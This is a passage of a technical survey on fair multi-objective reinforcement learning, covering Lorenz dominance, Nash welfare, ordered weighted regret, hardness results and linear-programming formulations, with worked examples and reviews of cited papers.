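| ab | (3, 1) | (1, 4) |
| ba | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| bb | (1, 5) | (1, 6) |

None of the four policies Pareto-dominates another, but bb Lorenz-dominates ab and ba. Neither aa nor bb Lorenz-dominates the other, because aa has the larger minimum and bb the larger total.

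A randomised policy that plays a with probability p in state 1 and always plays b in state 2 earns (1 + 2p, 5 − 4p). As p rises from 0 to 2/3, the smaller component grows while the total falls, so none of these vectors Lorenz-dominates another. Beyond p = 2/3, both the smaller component and the total fall. The Lorenz-optimal vectors are therefore the segment from (1, 5) to (7/3, 7/3). The policy aa is no longer Lorenz-optimal, because (7/3, 7/3) is better than its vector (2, 2) in both objectives.

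Dynamic programming fails here as it did for maximising the smaller of the two values. From state 2, (2, 2) Lorenz-dominates (0, 4), so a recursion that kept only Lorenz-optimal vectors would discard a in state 2, although in aa that action balances the earlier reward of (2, 0). A correct recursion has to keep all the Pareto-optimal vectors at intermediate states and apply the Lorenz comparison only at the start.

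Many fairness methods replace the partial order with a single score, the generalised Gini welfare. It sorts the components from smallest to largest and adds them up with positive, strictly decreasing weights, so the worst-off objective gets the largest weight. With two objectives and weights 0.9 and 0.1, the score equals 0.8 times the first entry of the Lorenz vector plus 0.1 times the second. Any such weights make the score a sum of the Lorenz entries with positive coefficients, so any policy that maximises it is Lorenz-optimal.

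Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) state in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that policies maximising such a score always lie in the convex coverage set, which contains the policies that some ordinary weighted sum selects. This holds when policies may randomise, but it can fail among deterministic policies. For example, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, aa scores 2 and the next best policy, bb, scores 1.4, yet no weighted sum selects aa. A learning method that uses weighted sums to find deterministic policies would therefore miss aa, the fairest policy.

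### The need for a common scale

Computing a Lorenz vector involves adding components and finding the smallest, neither of which makes sense if one component is in kilometres and another in minutes. Changing the units can also change which policies are Lorenz-optimal, although it does not affect Pareto dominance. If we record the second objective of the two-state example in units half the size, its numbers double, and the four vectors become (2, 4), (3, 2), (0, 12) and (1, 10). The total for ba is now 12, compared with 11 for bb, so ba joins the Lorenz-optimal policies.

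The objection is weak when the objectives measure the same thing for different people. Michailidis and colleagues plan public transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam, with one objective for each group of neighbourhoods. Each group's reward is the share of its travel demand that the new line satisfies, so the rewards are comparable across groups.

A decision-maker can rescale objectives that measure different things so that each runs from 0 to 1, but the choice of endpoints still implicitly sets an exchange rate between them. A more principled version of this idea, which the next section starts from, is to measure each objective's regret, its shortfall from the best value it could reach if optimized alone.

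Nash welfare, the product of the components or equivalently their geometric mean, removes the dependence on units. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying one objective by a positive constant multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. Nash welfare also respects the transfer principle. If two components differ by g, moving δ from the larger to the smaller changes their product by δ(g − δ), which is positive when 0 < δ < g. If all values are positive, a policy with the highest product is therefore Lorenz-optimal in every choice of units.

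In the two-state example, the product of the two objectives is largest when the policy plays a with probability 3/8 in state 1 and b in state 2. This policy earns (1.75, 3.5), which lies on the Lorenz-optimal segment. Doubling the second objective changes this to (1.75, 7), which is still Lorenz-optimal.

Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give an axiomatic argument for Nash welfare. They prove that, when every state has at least four actions, it is the only measure that satisfies their four axioms, up to a monotone transformation. One axiom requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio of their values for each objective. The minimum and the generalised Gini welfare both violate this axiom. They also prove that, with n objectives, a policy with the highest Nash welfare gives each objective at least 1/n of what it would get under a policy that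 maximises the minimum. In the example, that guarantee is half of 7/3, and the actual values are well above it.

Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero for each objective, because adding a constant to one objective can change which policy is best. It also selects a single trade-off, whereas Lorenz dominance leaves the decision-maker a range to choose from.

### Averages and single runs

Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin and earns (10, 0) or (0, 10) depending on the result. Its value vector is (5, 5), so Lorenz dominance ranks it equal to a policy that always earns (5, 5) and above one that always earns (4.9, 4.9), even though one objective receives 0 in every run. The policy with value (7/3, 7/3) in the two-state example has the same defect to a lesser degree. Each run earns either (3, 1) or (1, 5), while the discarded policy aa always earns (2, 2).

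Whether this matters depends on when people feel the consequences. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, compare two commuters. One has a monthly travel budget and wants to arrive on time at least 75% of the time, so monthly averages count. The other cannot be late on any day, so each trip must be good by itself.

Expected values also capture a kind of fairness that single runs do not. Suppose a policy must give an indivisible prize worth 10 to one of two people. Whether it tosses a coin or always favours the same person, one person gets 0 in every run. The coin toss is fairer, but this shows only in the expected values, which are (5, 5) for the coin toss and (10, 0) for the other policy.

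For people like the second commuter, it is natural to apply the welfare function W to the rewards of each run and then average. This gives expected welfare, whereas the welfare of expectations averages the rewards first. For a concave W, such as the minimum or the geometric mean, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expectations. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes averaging first as the standard approach, but includes a case in which one policy has 50% more expected reward than another in both objectives and still scores zero welfare on every run.

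The two criteria can also select different policies. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions and two objectives, using the sum of logarithms as the welfare function, which ranks outcomes by their product. Choosing between the first and third actions with a fair coin gives expected rewards with a product of 25, although the product on every run is 9. The second action gives a product of 16 in both cases. Rewards of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) fit these numbers. The coin toss therefore has the higher welfare of expected rewards, while the second action has the higher expected welfare. Weighted sums select only the first or third action.

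Expected welfare is the harder of the two to optimise, because a policy may need memory of what each objective has received so far. Fan and colleagues describe a process that first gives a reward of 1 to one of n people at random. The policy then chooses one person to leave out and gives everyone else a reward of 1. A policy with memory can leave out the person already rewarded, so everyone ends with 1 and the Nash welfare is 1. A stationary policy's choice cannot depend on who was rewarded, so it leaves out the right person with probability 1/n. Otherwise somebody ends with nothing and the Nash welfare is 0, so the expected Nash welfare is 1/n.

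Fan and colleagues also prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, so there is a constant factor within which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the optimum unless P = NP. The proof is a reduction from a problem about dividing indivisible goods that was already known to be APX-hard. Each state is an item, each action gives it to one person, and the reward is the value that person puts on it. The process moves through the items in a fixed order, so each run produces a division of the goods. Planning is therefore APX-hard even when the process is deterministic.

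This result requires the number of people to grow, but exact optimisation is NP-hard even for two. Suppose both people assign the same value to each item, and let W be the minimum of their two totals. Some policy has an expected minimum of half the total value exactly when the items can be split into two sets of equal value, which is Subset Sum with a target of half the total. Randomising does not help, because each run produces one division of the items, and the average minimum over runs cannot exceed that of the best division.

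The welfare of expectations, by contrast, is concave in the occupancy measure whenever W is concave, so convex optimisation can maximise it over randomised policies. Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2021) use this approach for long-run average rewards. For the minimum and the generalised Gini welfare, a linear program is enough.

*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) proposes comparing whole distributions of rewards when nobody knows the welfare function in advance. It builds on first-order stochastic dominance, under which one distribution is at least as good as another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every target. By this test, the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) and the certain (5, 5) are incomparable rather than equal, because the coin toss has a better chance of reaching (10, 0) and a worse chance of reaching (5, 5). The rest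 of this section returns to expected values, which Lorenz dominance compares.

### How many Lorenz-optimal vectors there are

The Lorenz-optimal set is sometimes much smaller than the Pareto front. In Hansen's family, a policy assigns each of the rewards 1, 2, 4 and so on to one of two objectives. All the resulting vectors have the same total, so only the most even ones are Lorenz-optimal. The 21-state version has about a million Pareto-optimal vectors but only two Lorenz-optimal ones, which are mirror images of each other.

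Perny and colleagues show that, after a small change to the family, Lorenz optimality no longer reduces the number of optimal vectors. Each reward now counts double if it goes to the second objective, which also receives a large bonus at the start. With three choices and a bonus of 34, the vectors are (0, 48), (1, 46), (2, 44) and so on up to (7, 34). The first objective is always the worse off, and each extra unit it receives takes two from the second. The Lorenz vectors are (0, 48), (1, 47), (2, 46) and so on up to (7, 41). None of these dominates another, so all the original vectors are Lorenz-optimal, and their number doubles with each extra state.

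Randomisation replaces these vectors with a single segment, which has only two corners, but in other MDPs the Lorenz front of randomised policies can have exponentially many. One example is the family of F and G states from the previous section, started from Fₖ, with the second objective's rewards multiplied by 2ᵏ and a bonus of 2 then added to that objective at the first step. The second objective's value is always larger than the first's. Moving along any edge of the front towards the first objective raises the first value by less than it lowers the second, so the minimum rises and the total falls. Every point on the Pareto front is therefore Lorenz-optimal, and the front still has 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 corners.

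### Finding one Lorenz-optimal policy

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a Lorenz-optimal deterministic policy. A Pareto-optimal one can be found in polynomial time by solving the MDP for a single weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights.

The proof reuses the subset-sum construction. The numbers have total A, and a deterministic policy that selects numbers adding up to t earns (t/A, 1 − t/A). The two components always sum to 1, so every deterministic policy is Pareto-optimal, and the Lorenz-optimal ones are those closest to an even split. With the numbers 3, 5 and 6, the best split is 6 against 8, so the Lorenz-optimal vectors are (6/14, 8/14) and (8/14, 6/14). If we replace 6 by 8, the numbers split evenly, and every Lorenz-optimal policy earns (1/2, 1/2).

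An algorithm that returned any Lorenz-optimal deterministic policy would therefore reveal whether the numbers split evenly, since the answer can be read from that policy's value vector. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, so finding a single Lorenz-optimal deterministic policy is NP-hard. The problem is hard even without random transitions. Replacing the rewards 1, 2, 4 in Hansen's row with arbitrary integers gives the same problem, and Perny and colleagues cite an earlier proof that deciding whether some policy Lorenz-dominates a given vector is NP-hard even when transitions are deterministic.

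Subset Sum is hard only for long numbers, but the Hamiltonian-cycle reduction shows that the problem for stationary policies is hard even with short ones. In the reduction's two-objective version, the two totals of every deterministic stationary policy on a graph with N vertices sum to N. With ten vertices, a Hamiltonian cycle earns about (1.54, 8.46). Adding about 0.69 per step to the first objective under every policy raises this to (8.46, 8.46). The sum is still the same for all policies, and any other return time to the start gives a less even split, so a Lorenz-optimal policy follows a Hamiltonian cycle whenever the graph has one. The gaps between policies shrink only polynomially as N grows, so the problem is strongly NP-hard when the discount factor is part of the input. For the same reason, a fully polynomial approximation scheme for deterministic stationary policies would imply P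 = NP.

With randomised policies, linear programming solves the problem, once the sum of the k smallest components has been put into linear form. Requiring this sum to be at least η means requiring every group of k components to add up to at least η. With 20 objectives and k = 10, that is 184,756 inequalities. Perny and colleagues use a much shorter formulation due to Ogryczak and Śliwiński, which adds a variable t and one variable bᵢ for each objective:

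maximise k·t − Σ bᵢ, subject to t − bᵢ ≤ zᵢ and bᵢ ≥ 0 for every i,

where z is the value vector. The constraints say that each zᵢ is at least t − bᵢ. Adding this up over the k smallest components shows that their sum is at least k·t − Σ bᵢ. Setting t equal to the k-th smallest component makes the two sides equal, so the maximum is exactly Lₖ(z). For z = (3, 5, 6) and k = 2, t = 5 requires b₁ = 2 and gives 10 − 2 = 8, which is 3 + 5. Setting t = 4 gives only 7.

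Because this is a maximisation, any values of t and b that bring k·t − Σ bᵢ up to η prove that Lₖ(z) is at least η. One linear program can therefore check a whole target Lorenz vector (η₁, …, ηₙ). It maximises the total z₁ + … + zₙ under these constraints:

- x satisfies the flow constraints of an occupancy measure, and zᵢ = Σ x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for each objective i.
- k·tₖ − Σ bᵢₖ ≥ ηₖ for k from 1 to n − 1.
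- tₖ − bᵢₖ ≤ zᵢ and bᵢₖ ≥ 0 for all i and k.

The target is achievable exactly when the maximum is at least ηₙ. Twenty objectives need only 399 extra variables. In the two-state example, requiring the smaller component to be at least 2 gives (2, 3), with a total of 5.

Dropping the targets and maximising a positively weighted sum of the expressions k·tₖ − Σ bᵢₖ for k from 1 to n gives one Lorenz-optimal policy. This sum is again the generalised Gini welfare. In the two-state example, the result is (7/3, 7/3) if the weights count the smaller component more than twice as much as the larger one, and (1, 5) if they count it between one and two times as much.

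### Approximating the whole Lorenz front

An ε-cover of the Lorenz-optimal vectors is a set of achievable vectors that contains, for every Lorenz-optimal x, some y with (1 + ε)L(y) at least L(x) in every entry. Perny and colleagues give two ways to compute one.

The simpler method first computes an ε-cover of the Pareto front, then discards the vectors whose Lorenz vectors are dominated by those of other vectors in the cover. This works because scaling a vector by 1 + ε scales its Lorenz vector by the same factor. If (1 + ε)y is at least x in every objective, then (1 + ε)L(y) is at least L(x) in every entry. With a fixed number of objectives and randomised policies, both phases run in polynomial time, so the method is a fully polynomial approximation scheme.

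The direct method places the grid of powers of 1 + ε over the Lorenz vectors and solves the linear program above at the grid points, without computing the Pareto cover. Since the entries of a Lorenz vector never decrease, most combinations of grid lines cannot occur. For three objectives with values up to 10,000 and a tolerance of 10%, the grid has about a fifth as many cells as the Pareto grid. The method also skips every grid point that the previous solution already covers. For deterministic policies, both methods need mixed-integer programs and lose their polynomial guarantee.

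Perny and colleagues timed the two methods on random MDPs with 50 states, 5 actions, 3 objectives and a discount factor of 0.9. The times are averages over ten runs, in seconds.

| Tolerance | Two-phase method | Direct method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 265.7 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 169.4 | 4.8 |
| 15% | 126.7 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 101.7 | 4.2 |

The direct method was about 50 times faster than the two-phase method at the tightest tolerance. Tightening the tolerance from 20% to 5% added only about a second to its running time, while the two-phase method spent most of its time on parts of the Pareto front that it later discarded. However, the models were small, and the number of grid cells still grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

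For two objectives, the greedy method from the previous section finds the smallest Lorenz cover when applied to the smaller component and the total instead of the objectives themselves. On the modified Hansen family with 31 states, Perny and colleagues found that four vectors cover all the Lorenz-optimal ones to within 5% and one covers them to within 20%. Covering the Pareto front takes 15 and 4 vectors at the same tolerances. One vector is enough at 20% because the totals in this family vary by only about a sixth, so a policy that nearly maximizes the smaller component is also close to optimal for the total.

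### Learning fair policies from experience

The methods above require known transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning instead estimates good policies from experience, and its guarantees for fair objectives vary much more.

Mandal and Gan give some of the strongest regret bounds for learning policies that maximise a welfare function. Their algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. For the minimum and the generalised Gini welfare, its regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over T episodes, grows roughly as H²S√(AT), where H is the number of steps per episode and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The average shortfall per episode shrinks to zero as T grows. For Nash welfare, the bound grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They prove that some exponential growth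 is unavoidable, partly because they define Nash welfare as the product of the objectives' values, which can be as large as Hⁿ for n objectives.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) focuses on the smallest component, which is the first entry of the Lorenz vector. By linear programming duality, the highest achievable minimum equals the best weighted sum of the components, minimised over all weights that sum to 1. The best weighted sum is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights, so a learner can search for the minimising weights by adjusting them gradually while it solves ordinary single-reward problems, without a model of the transitions. In the two-state example, the best weighted sum is lowest at weights 2/3 and 1/3, where it is 7/3, the highest achievable minimum. The policies ab and bb tie at those weights, but each alone has a minimum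 of 1, so the learner must also find the right mixture of them.

Michailidis and colleagues train one neural network to imitate good past runs, with the desired reward vector as an input. Their method, Lorenz Conditioned Networks, keeps the experiences closest to the current Lorenz-optimal ones, while the older Pareto Conditioned Networks keep those closest to the Pareto front. On the Xi'an transport problem with ten groups, the Pareto version ended with more than 60 policies and the Lorenz version with fewer than ten.

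The Lorenz version also did better, whatever the number of groups, on a score that multiplies the total reward by a measure of equality. With more than six groups, it even did better on average for decision-makers who use ordinary weighted sums, although the Pareto version should suit them. This is probably because a network learns a short list of targets more reliably than a long one. But the paper's theorem covers only how the sets for different values of λ fit inside one another, and does not guarantee that the trained network finds Lorenz-optimal policies.

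Expected welfare is harder to learn, as explained earlier. Fan and colleagues adapt Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each state and action. Their version stores these estimates as vectors, adds the rewards received so far, and picks the action whose total has the highest welfare. In two simulated environments, it achieved the highest average Nash welfare of the methods they compared.

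Their proof that the table converges has a gap. It assumes that one update brings any two tables closer together, but this can fail. Suppose one table offers the vectors (4, 1) and (1, 4.01), and another offers (4, 1.01) and (1, 4). The tables differ by only 0.01, but the update chooses (1, 4.01) from the first and (4, 1.01) from the second, which are about 3 apart. Fan and colleagues also do not claim that the resulting policy is optimal.

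Kim and colleagues use one framework for both averages and single runs. A function F scores each run on one or more measures, and a concave function G combines the expected scores. The objective is the welfare of expectations if F leaves the returns unchanged, and expected welfare if G is a sum. Together, F can express how much each person values a whole run, and G can keep the expected values balanced between people.

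To handle F, they include the rewards received so far in the state and give each action a scalar reward equal to the change it makes in F. If F is the minimum and the rewards so far are (2, 0), an action that adds (0, 2) raises the minimum from 0 to 2, so its scalar reward is 2. These scalar rewards add up to the score of the whole run, so expected scores are linear in the occupancy measure of the enlarged process. Choosing a policy is then a convex program even if F is not concave.

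The enlarged process is the obstacle, because there can be infinitely many possible accumulated rewards. AETDICE, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues build on this program, learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and does not solve the program exactly. It adds a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, which makes learning from limited data more reliable but shifts the optimum towards that behaviour.

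## Ordered weighted regret

Lorenz dominance often leaves several policies to choose from, and it requires objectives that share a scale. Ordered weighted regret (OWR), which Ogryczak, Perny and Weng proposed in 2011, gives every policy a single score. The score combines how far each objective falls short of the best value it could reach, with the most weight on the largest shortfalls. If policies may randomise, one linear program finds a policy with the lowest score. But the best policy depends on where the process starts, so dynamic programming cannot find it.

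### What simpler scores miss

The ideal point lists the best expected value each objective could reach if the others did not matter. An objective's regret under a policy is its ideal value minus the value the policy obtains. Suppose the ideal point is (9, 7, 6) and we are choosing among three policies.

| Value vector | Total | Smallest value | Regrets | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 4, 5) | 17 | 4 | (1, 3, 1) | 3 |
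| (9, 2, 6) | 17 | 2 | (0, 5, 0) | 5 |
| (6, 7, 4) | 17 | 4 | (3, 0, 2) | 3 |

A plain sum gives the two policies the same score, although the second sacrifices one objective to perfect the other two. Unequal weights would break the tie, but they favour particular objectives rather than whichever one is doing badly. In *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2010), Perny and Weng tested weighted sums on 100 random problems in which a robot crosses a grid and each move is good for one objective and poor for the other. In most cases the weighted sum gave a badly unbalanced policy.

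Maximising the smallest value (maximin) rules out the second policy but ties the other two. It also ignores the best value possible for each objective. In the two-state example, starting in state 1, maximin selects (7/3, 7/3), which leaves the first objective 2/3 below its best value of 3 and the second 11/3 below its best value of 6.

Minimising the largest regret (minimax regret) corrects for this, but it still ties the first and third policies, because both have a largest regret of 3. *Robust Min-Max (Regret) Optimization using Ordered Weighted Averaging* (Baak, Goerigk and colleagues, 2023) calls this the drowning effect, since one bad outcome hides all the others. Even (8, 4, 4) would be optimal under minimax regret, since its largest regret is also 3, although (8, 4, 5) dominates it.

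Perny and Weng used the augmented Tchebycheff norm, which adds a small multiple ε of the total regret to the largest regret. This rules out dominated policies. Their policies stayed balanced even on grids where a large bonus in the starting state made every deterministic policy unbalanced. In the table, the first and third policies both have a largest regret of 3 and a total regret of 5, so both score 3 + 5ε. With three or more objectives, the regrets between the largest and the smallest affect the norm only through the total.

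### Sorting and weighting the regrets

OWR sorts the regrets from largest to smallest, ρ₍₁₎ ≥ ρ₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ ρ₍ₙ₎, and adds them up with weights that are positive and strictly decreasing:

OWR = w₁ρ₍₁₎ + w₂ρ₍₂₎ + … + wₙρ₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0.

With weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the policy worth (8, 4, 5) scores 3/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 12/6, the policy worth (6, 7, 4) scores 3/2 + 2/3 = 13/6, and the policy worth (9, 2, 6) scores 5/2 = 15/6. Lower scores are better, so OWR ranks the policies in that order.

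A policy with the lowest OWR is Pareto-optimal because the weights are positive. If one value vector dominates another, none of its regrets is larger and at least one is smaller. The same is true after sorting the regrets, so its OWR is lower.

The decreasing weights favour equal regrets. Suppose a change of policy moves two objectives' regrets from 5 and 1 to 4 and 2. The total is unchanged, but the score falls because the larger regret carries more weight.

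The same property appears in general if we write Rₖ for the sum of the k largest regrets. Setting wₙ₊₁ = 0, we get

OWR = (w₁ − w₂)R₁ + (w₂ − w₃)R₂ + … + (wₙ − wₙ₊₁)Rₙ.

For (8, 4, 5) the partial sums are 3, 4 and 5, each with coefficient 1/6, which gives 12/6 again. For (6, 7, 4) they are 3, 5 and 5, and for (9, 2, 6) they are 5, 5 and 5. Each partial sum for (8, 4, 5) is at most the corresponding one for (6, 7, 4), which is at most the corresponding one for (9, 2, 6). Every choice of strictly decreasing positive weights therefore ranks (8, 4, 5) first, (6, 7, 4) second and (9, 2, 6) third.

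Subtracting the ideal point from a value vector turns each component into a negative regret, and the Lorenz vector of the result is these partial sums with the sign reversed, (−R₁, …, −Rₙ). A policy with the lowest OWR is therefore Lorenz-optimal for the shifted values. Ogryczak and Śliwiński (2003), in *On solving linear programs with the ordered weighted averaging objective*, point out that the converse holds for linear problems. Each policy that is Lorenz-optimal for the shifted values among randomised policies therefore has the lowest OWR for some weights.

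A policy with the lowest OWR need not be Lorenz-optimal for the original values. From state 2 of the two-state example, every policy earns a total of 4, so Lorenz dominance selects (2, 2). The ideal point there is (2, 4), and OWR selects (1, 3), which leaves each objective 1 short of its best.

OWR may also accept a larger worst regret in exchange for smaller regrets in other scenarios. Baak and colleagues give an example with three routes through a network and four cost scenarios. One route's two largest regrets are 7 and 6, while another route has regrets of 8, 3, 0 and 0. Minimax regret picks the first route. With weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, OWR prefers the second to the first, because the second scores 5.7 and the first at least 6.

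### Choosing the reference point and the scale

Finding the ideal point means solving one ordinary MDP for each objective. Each of these MDPs has a deterministic optimal policy, so the ideal point is the same whether or not policies may randomise.

Regrets, like Lorenz vectors, depend on units, so OWR allows each objective's regret to be multiplied by a positive scaling factor before sorting. Perny and Weng divide each regret by the distance between the objective's ideal value and an estimate of its worst value on the Pareto front. The true worst value is generally difficult to compute, so they take the policies that are best for each single objective and use the lowest value that any of them gives the objective being scaled.

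In the two-state example, starting in state 1, the best policy for the first objective earns (3, 1) and the best policy for the second earns (0, 6). The lowest values are 0 and 1, and the ranges are 3 and 5. With weights 0.9 and 0.1, the best policy for the scaled regrets earns (18/11, 41/11), so each objective loses 5/11 of its range. Doubling one objective's numbers would double both its regret and its range, so the choice would stay the same.

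In *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, Ogryczak, Perny and Weng (2013) extended the method with a weighted form of ordered averaging, in which a second set of weights can make some objectives more important than others. They tried it on robot navigation and inventory management.

Regret-based criteria also have the weakness that adding a policy that would not be chosen can change the ranking of the others. Suppose we add a fourth policy worth (0, 10, 0) to the three-policy example. The ideal point rises to (9, 10, 6). The score of (8, 4, 5) becomes 21/6 and that of (6, 7, 4) becomes 17/6, so the winner changes, even though the new policy comes last with a score of 39/6. Lorenz dominance and maximin avoid this problem because their comparison of two policies does not depend on which others are available.

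A decision-maker can limit this problem by fixing the reference point in advance. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows for this by distinguishing the available options from those against which regret is measured. If the fourth policy is unrealistic, leaving it out of the second set keeps the ideal point at (9, 7, 6).

Regret is also useful when there is one objective but its exact reward function is unknown. Each candidate reward function can then serve as an objective, and a policy with low regret for all of them does nearly as well as possible whichever is right. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) minimises the largest regret over a set of reward functions, which may be infinite. It solves a linear program with a few candidates, finds the reward function and rival policy that give the solution the largest regret, adds them to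 the program and repeats. This took relatively few rounds in its experiments. According to the paper, a stage-by-stage calculation is unworkable because an imagined opponent could then choose a different reward function at each stage.

### Why the best policy depends on the start

From state 1 of the two-state example, the ideal point is (3, 6). A policy that plays a with probability p in state 1 and always plays b in state 2 has regrets 2 − 2p and 1 + 4p. At p = 1/6, the policy earns (4/3, 13/3) and both regrets are 5/3, so its OWR with weights 0.9 and 0.1 is also 5/3.

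No policy has a lower OWR. With these weights, OWR is at least (2ρ₁ + ρ₂)/3, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two regrets, because sorting puts the 0.9 on the larger one. As calculated earlier, no policy has a weighted sum above 7 with weights 2 and 1. The ideal point's weighted sum is 12, so 2ρ₁ + ρ₂ is at least 5 and OWR is at least 5/3.

From state 2, the ideal point is (2, 4). Always playing a gives regrets (2, 0) and always playing b gives (0, 2), so each has an OWR of 1.8. An even mix of the two actions gives a value of (1, 3), with regrets (1, 1) and an OWR of 1. This is the lowest possible OWR because the two regrets always sum to 2.

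The best behaviour in state 2 therefore depends on the starting state. A decision-maker starting in state 1 plans to play b forever after the first step. Evaluated afresh from state 2, this plan has an OWR of 1.8, while an even mix has an OWR of 1. But switching to the even mix is suboptimal from state 1, where it gives regrets of 2.5 − 2p and 0.5 + 4p and an OWR of at least 11/6, reached at p = 1/3.

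Bellman's equation requires the best continuation from a state to be the same whatever came before. This fails here, as we can see by splitting each objective's regret into a sum of losses, one for each step. An action's loss is the best value obtainable from the current state, minus the reward and the discounted best value from the next state. In state 1, action a gives the second objective a loss of 4, and action b gives the first objective a loss of 2. With p = 1/6, the expected losses at the first step are (5/3, 2/3). Playing b forever afterwards adds (0, 1) and makes the regrets equal, while an even mix adds (1/2, 1/2) and leaves them at (13/6, 7/6). The best continuation is unbalanced because it offsets the unbalanced first step.

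Each objective's regret can therefore be computed step by step, but the ordered weighted sum of these regrets cannot. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly states that no scalar reward at each step can reproduce a fairness score applied to expected returns.

One remedy is to remember the rewards collected so far. Siddique and colleagues give an example in which a policy has already collected (10, 0) and must choose between a further (0, 10) and (5, 5). With weights 0.8 on the smaller total and 0.2 on the larger, (5, 5) scores higher on future rewards alone, 5 against 2. Once the earlier rewards are included, choosing (0, 10) gives (10, 10), which scores 10, while choosing (5, 5) gives (15, 5), which scores 7. When nothing is random, remembering the reward totals is enough to make dynamic programming work again, although the number of possible totals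 may be huge.

If the policy can randomise, choosing the best continuation given the losses that actually occurred is not enough. Suppose the policy chooses between a and b at random in state 1 and then continues in this way. After a, the losses so far are (0, 4), so it protects the second objective by playing a for ever. After b, they are (2, 0), so it plays b for ever. The lowest OWR such a policy can achieve is 1.75, by playing a with probability 1/4 in state 1. This is worse than 5/3 because OWR is computed from expected values over all runs. The best policy plays b in state 2 even after playing a, to make up for losses in runs where it played b in state 1.

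Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, find that using long-run average rewards can remove the same inconsistency for a closely related criterion. They assume that some policy can reach any state from any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The first few steps then have no effect on the long-run average, so the same policy can be optimal from every starting state. The ideal point is also the same from every starting state, so the conclusion carries over to OWR.

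Their lemma that some stationary policy is optimal in this setting is slightly too strong. Suppose staying in state A earns (1, 0), staying in state B earns (0, 1), and moving between them earns nothing. A policy that tosses a coin once to choose A or B and then stays there has expected averages of (1/2, 1/2). A stationary policy can serve both objectives only if it keeps moving between the states, and those moves earn nothing, so it can get as close to (1/2, 1/2) as desired but never reach it.

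### The linear program

With discounted rewards and randomised policies, a policy with the lowest OWR can be found in four steps:

1. Solve one ordinary MDP per objective to get the ideal values I₁, …, Iₙ from the given start.
2. Write the regrets as linear functions of the occupancy measure x, so that ρᵢ = λᵢ(Iᵢ − Σ x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a)), where λᵢ is the scaling factor.
3. Solve the linear program below.
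4. Convert x into a stationary policy by dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state.

The program uses the formulation for sorted partial sums from the previous section, turned round for minimisation. It has one variable tₖ for each k and one variable dᵢₖ for each pair of i and k:

minimise Σₖ (wₖ − wₖ₊₁)(k·tₖ + Σᵢ dᵢₖ)

subject to the flow constraints on x, and dᵢₖ ≥ ρᵢ − tₖ and dᵢₖ ≥ 0 for all i and k.

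For any fixed policy, the minimum of k·tₖ + Σᵢ dᵢₖ is Rₖ. The coefficients wₖ − wₖ₊₁ are positive, so minimizing the objective reduces each of these terms to Rₖ. If the weights increased with k, minimizing would make the corresponding terms as large as possible, and the program would be meaningless.

With n objectives, this adds n² + n variables. Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, and Baak and colleagues use a version that adds only 2n, which for 16 objectives means 32 variables instead of 272. It works because OWR is the largest sum of products obtainable by pairing each weight with a different regret. By linear programming duality, this maximum equals the minimum of Σ αₖ + Σ βᵢ subject to αₖ + βᵢ ≥ wᵢρₖ for every pair.

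A third version has one inequality for each order in which the regrets could be sorted. With 16 objectives, there are about 21 trillion orders, so the solver has to generate the inequalities as needed. Ogryczak and Śliwiński compared this version with the partial-sum version on random investment problems, using a 200 MHz computer. With 40 objectives and five other variables, the third version took 0.15 seconds and the partial-sum version about 2 seconds. With 200 other variables, the third version took 28.7 seconds and the partial-sum version 16.8 seconds. MDPs usually have few objectives and many state–action pairs, which favours the partial-sum version.

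In 2011, Ogryczak, Perny and Weng reduced the problem to a linear program and reported that the approach was efficient in their experiments. The extra variables are few compared with the number of states in a large MDP, although each regret involves the whole occupancy measure.

### Deterministic policies

Finding a deterministic policy with the lowest OWR is NP-hard, even with two objectives. In the subset-sum construction, the ideal point is (1, 1), and a policy that selects numbers adding up to t has regrets 1 − t/A and t/A. These sum to 1, so the lowest OWR is (w₁ + w₂)/2 exactly when the numbers can be split into two sets with equal sums.

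Related problems are also computationally hard. In *Approximating multiobjective combinatorial optimization problems with the OWA criterion*, Chassein, Goerigk and colleagues (2018) report that minimising an ordered average of costs is weakly NP-hard with two objectives for most basic network problems, and strongly NP-hard when the number of objectives is part of the input. One of these problems, finding a shortest path, is a special case of planning in an MDP with deterministic transitions.

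The exact method is again a mixed-integer program, but maximising the plain sum of the objectives takes much less computation and gives a guarantee. If the weights sum to 1, then because they decrease, OWR is at least the average regret and at most w₁ times the total regret. The policy that maximises the sum also minimises the total regret, so its OWR is at most w₁·n times the lowest possible OWR. Baak and colleagues prove this ratio for regrets in general optimisation problems.

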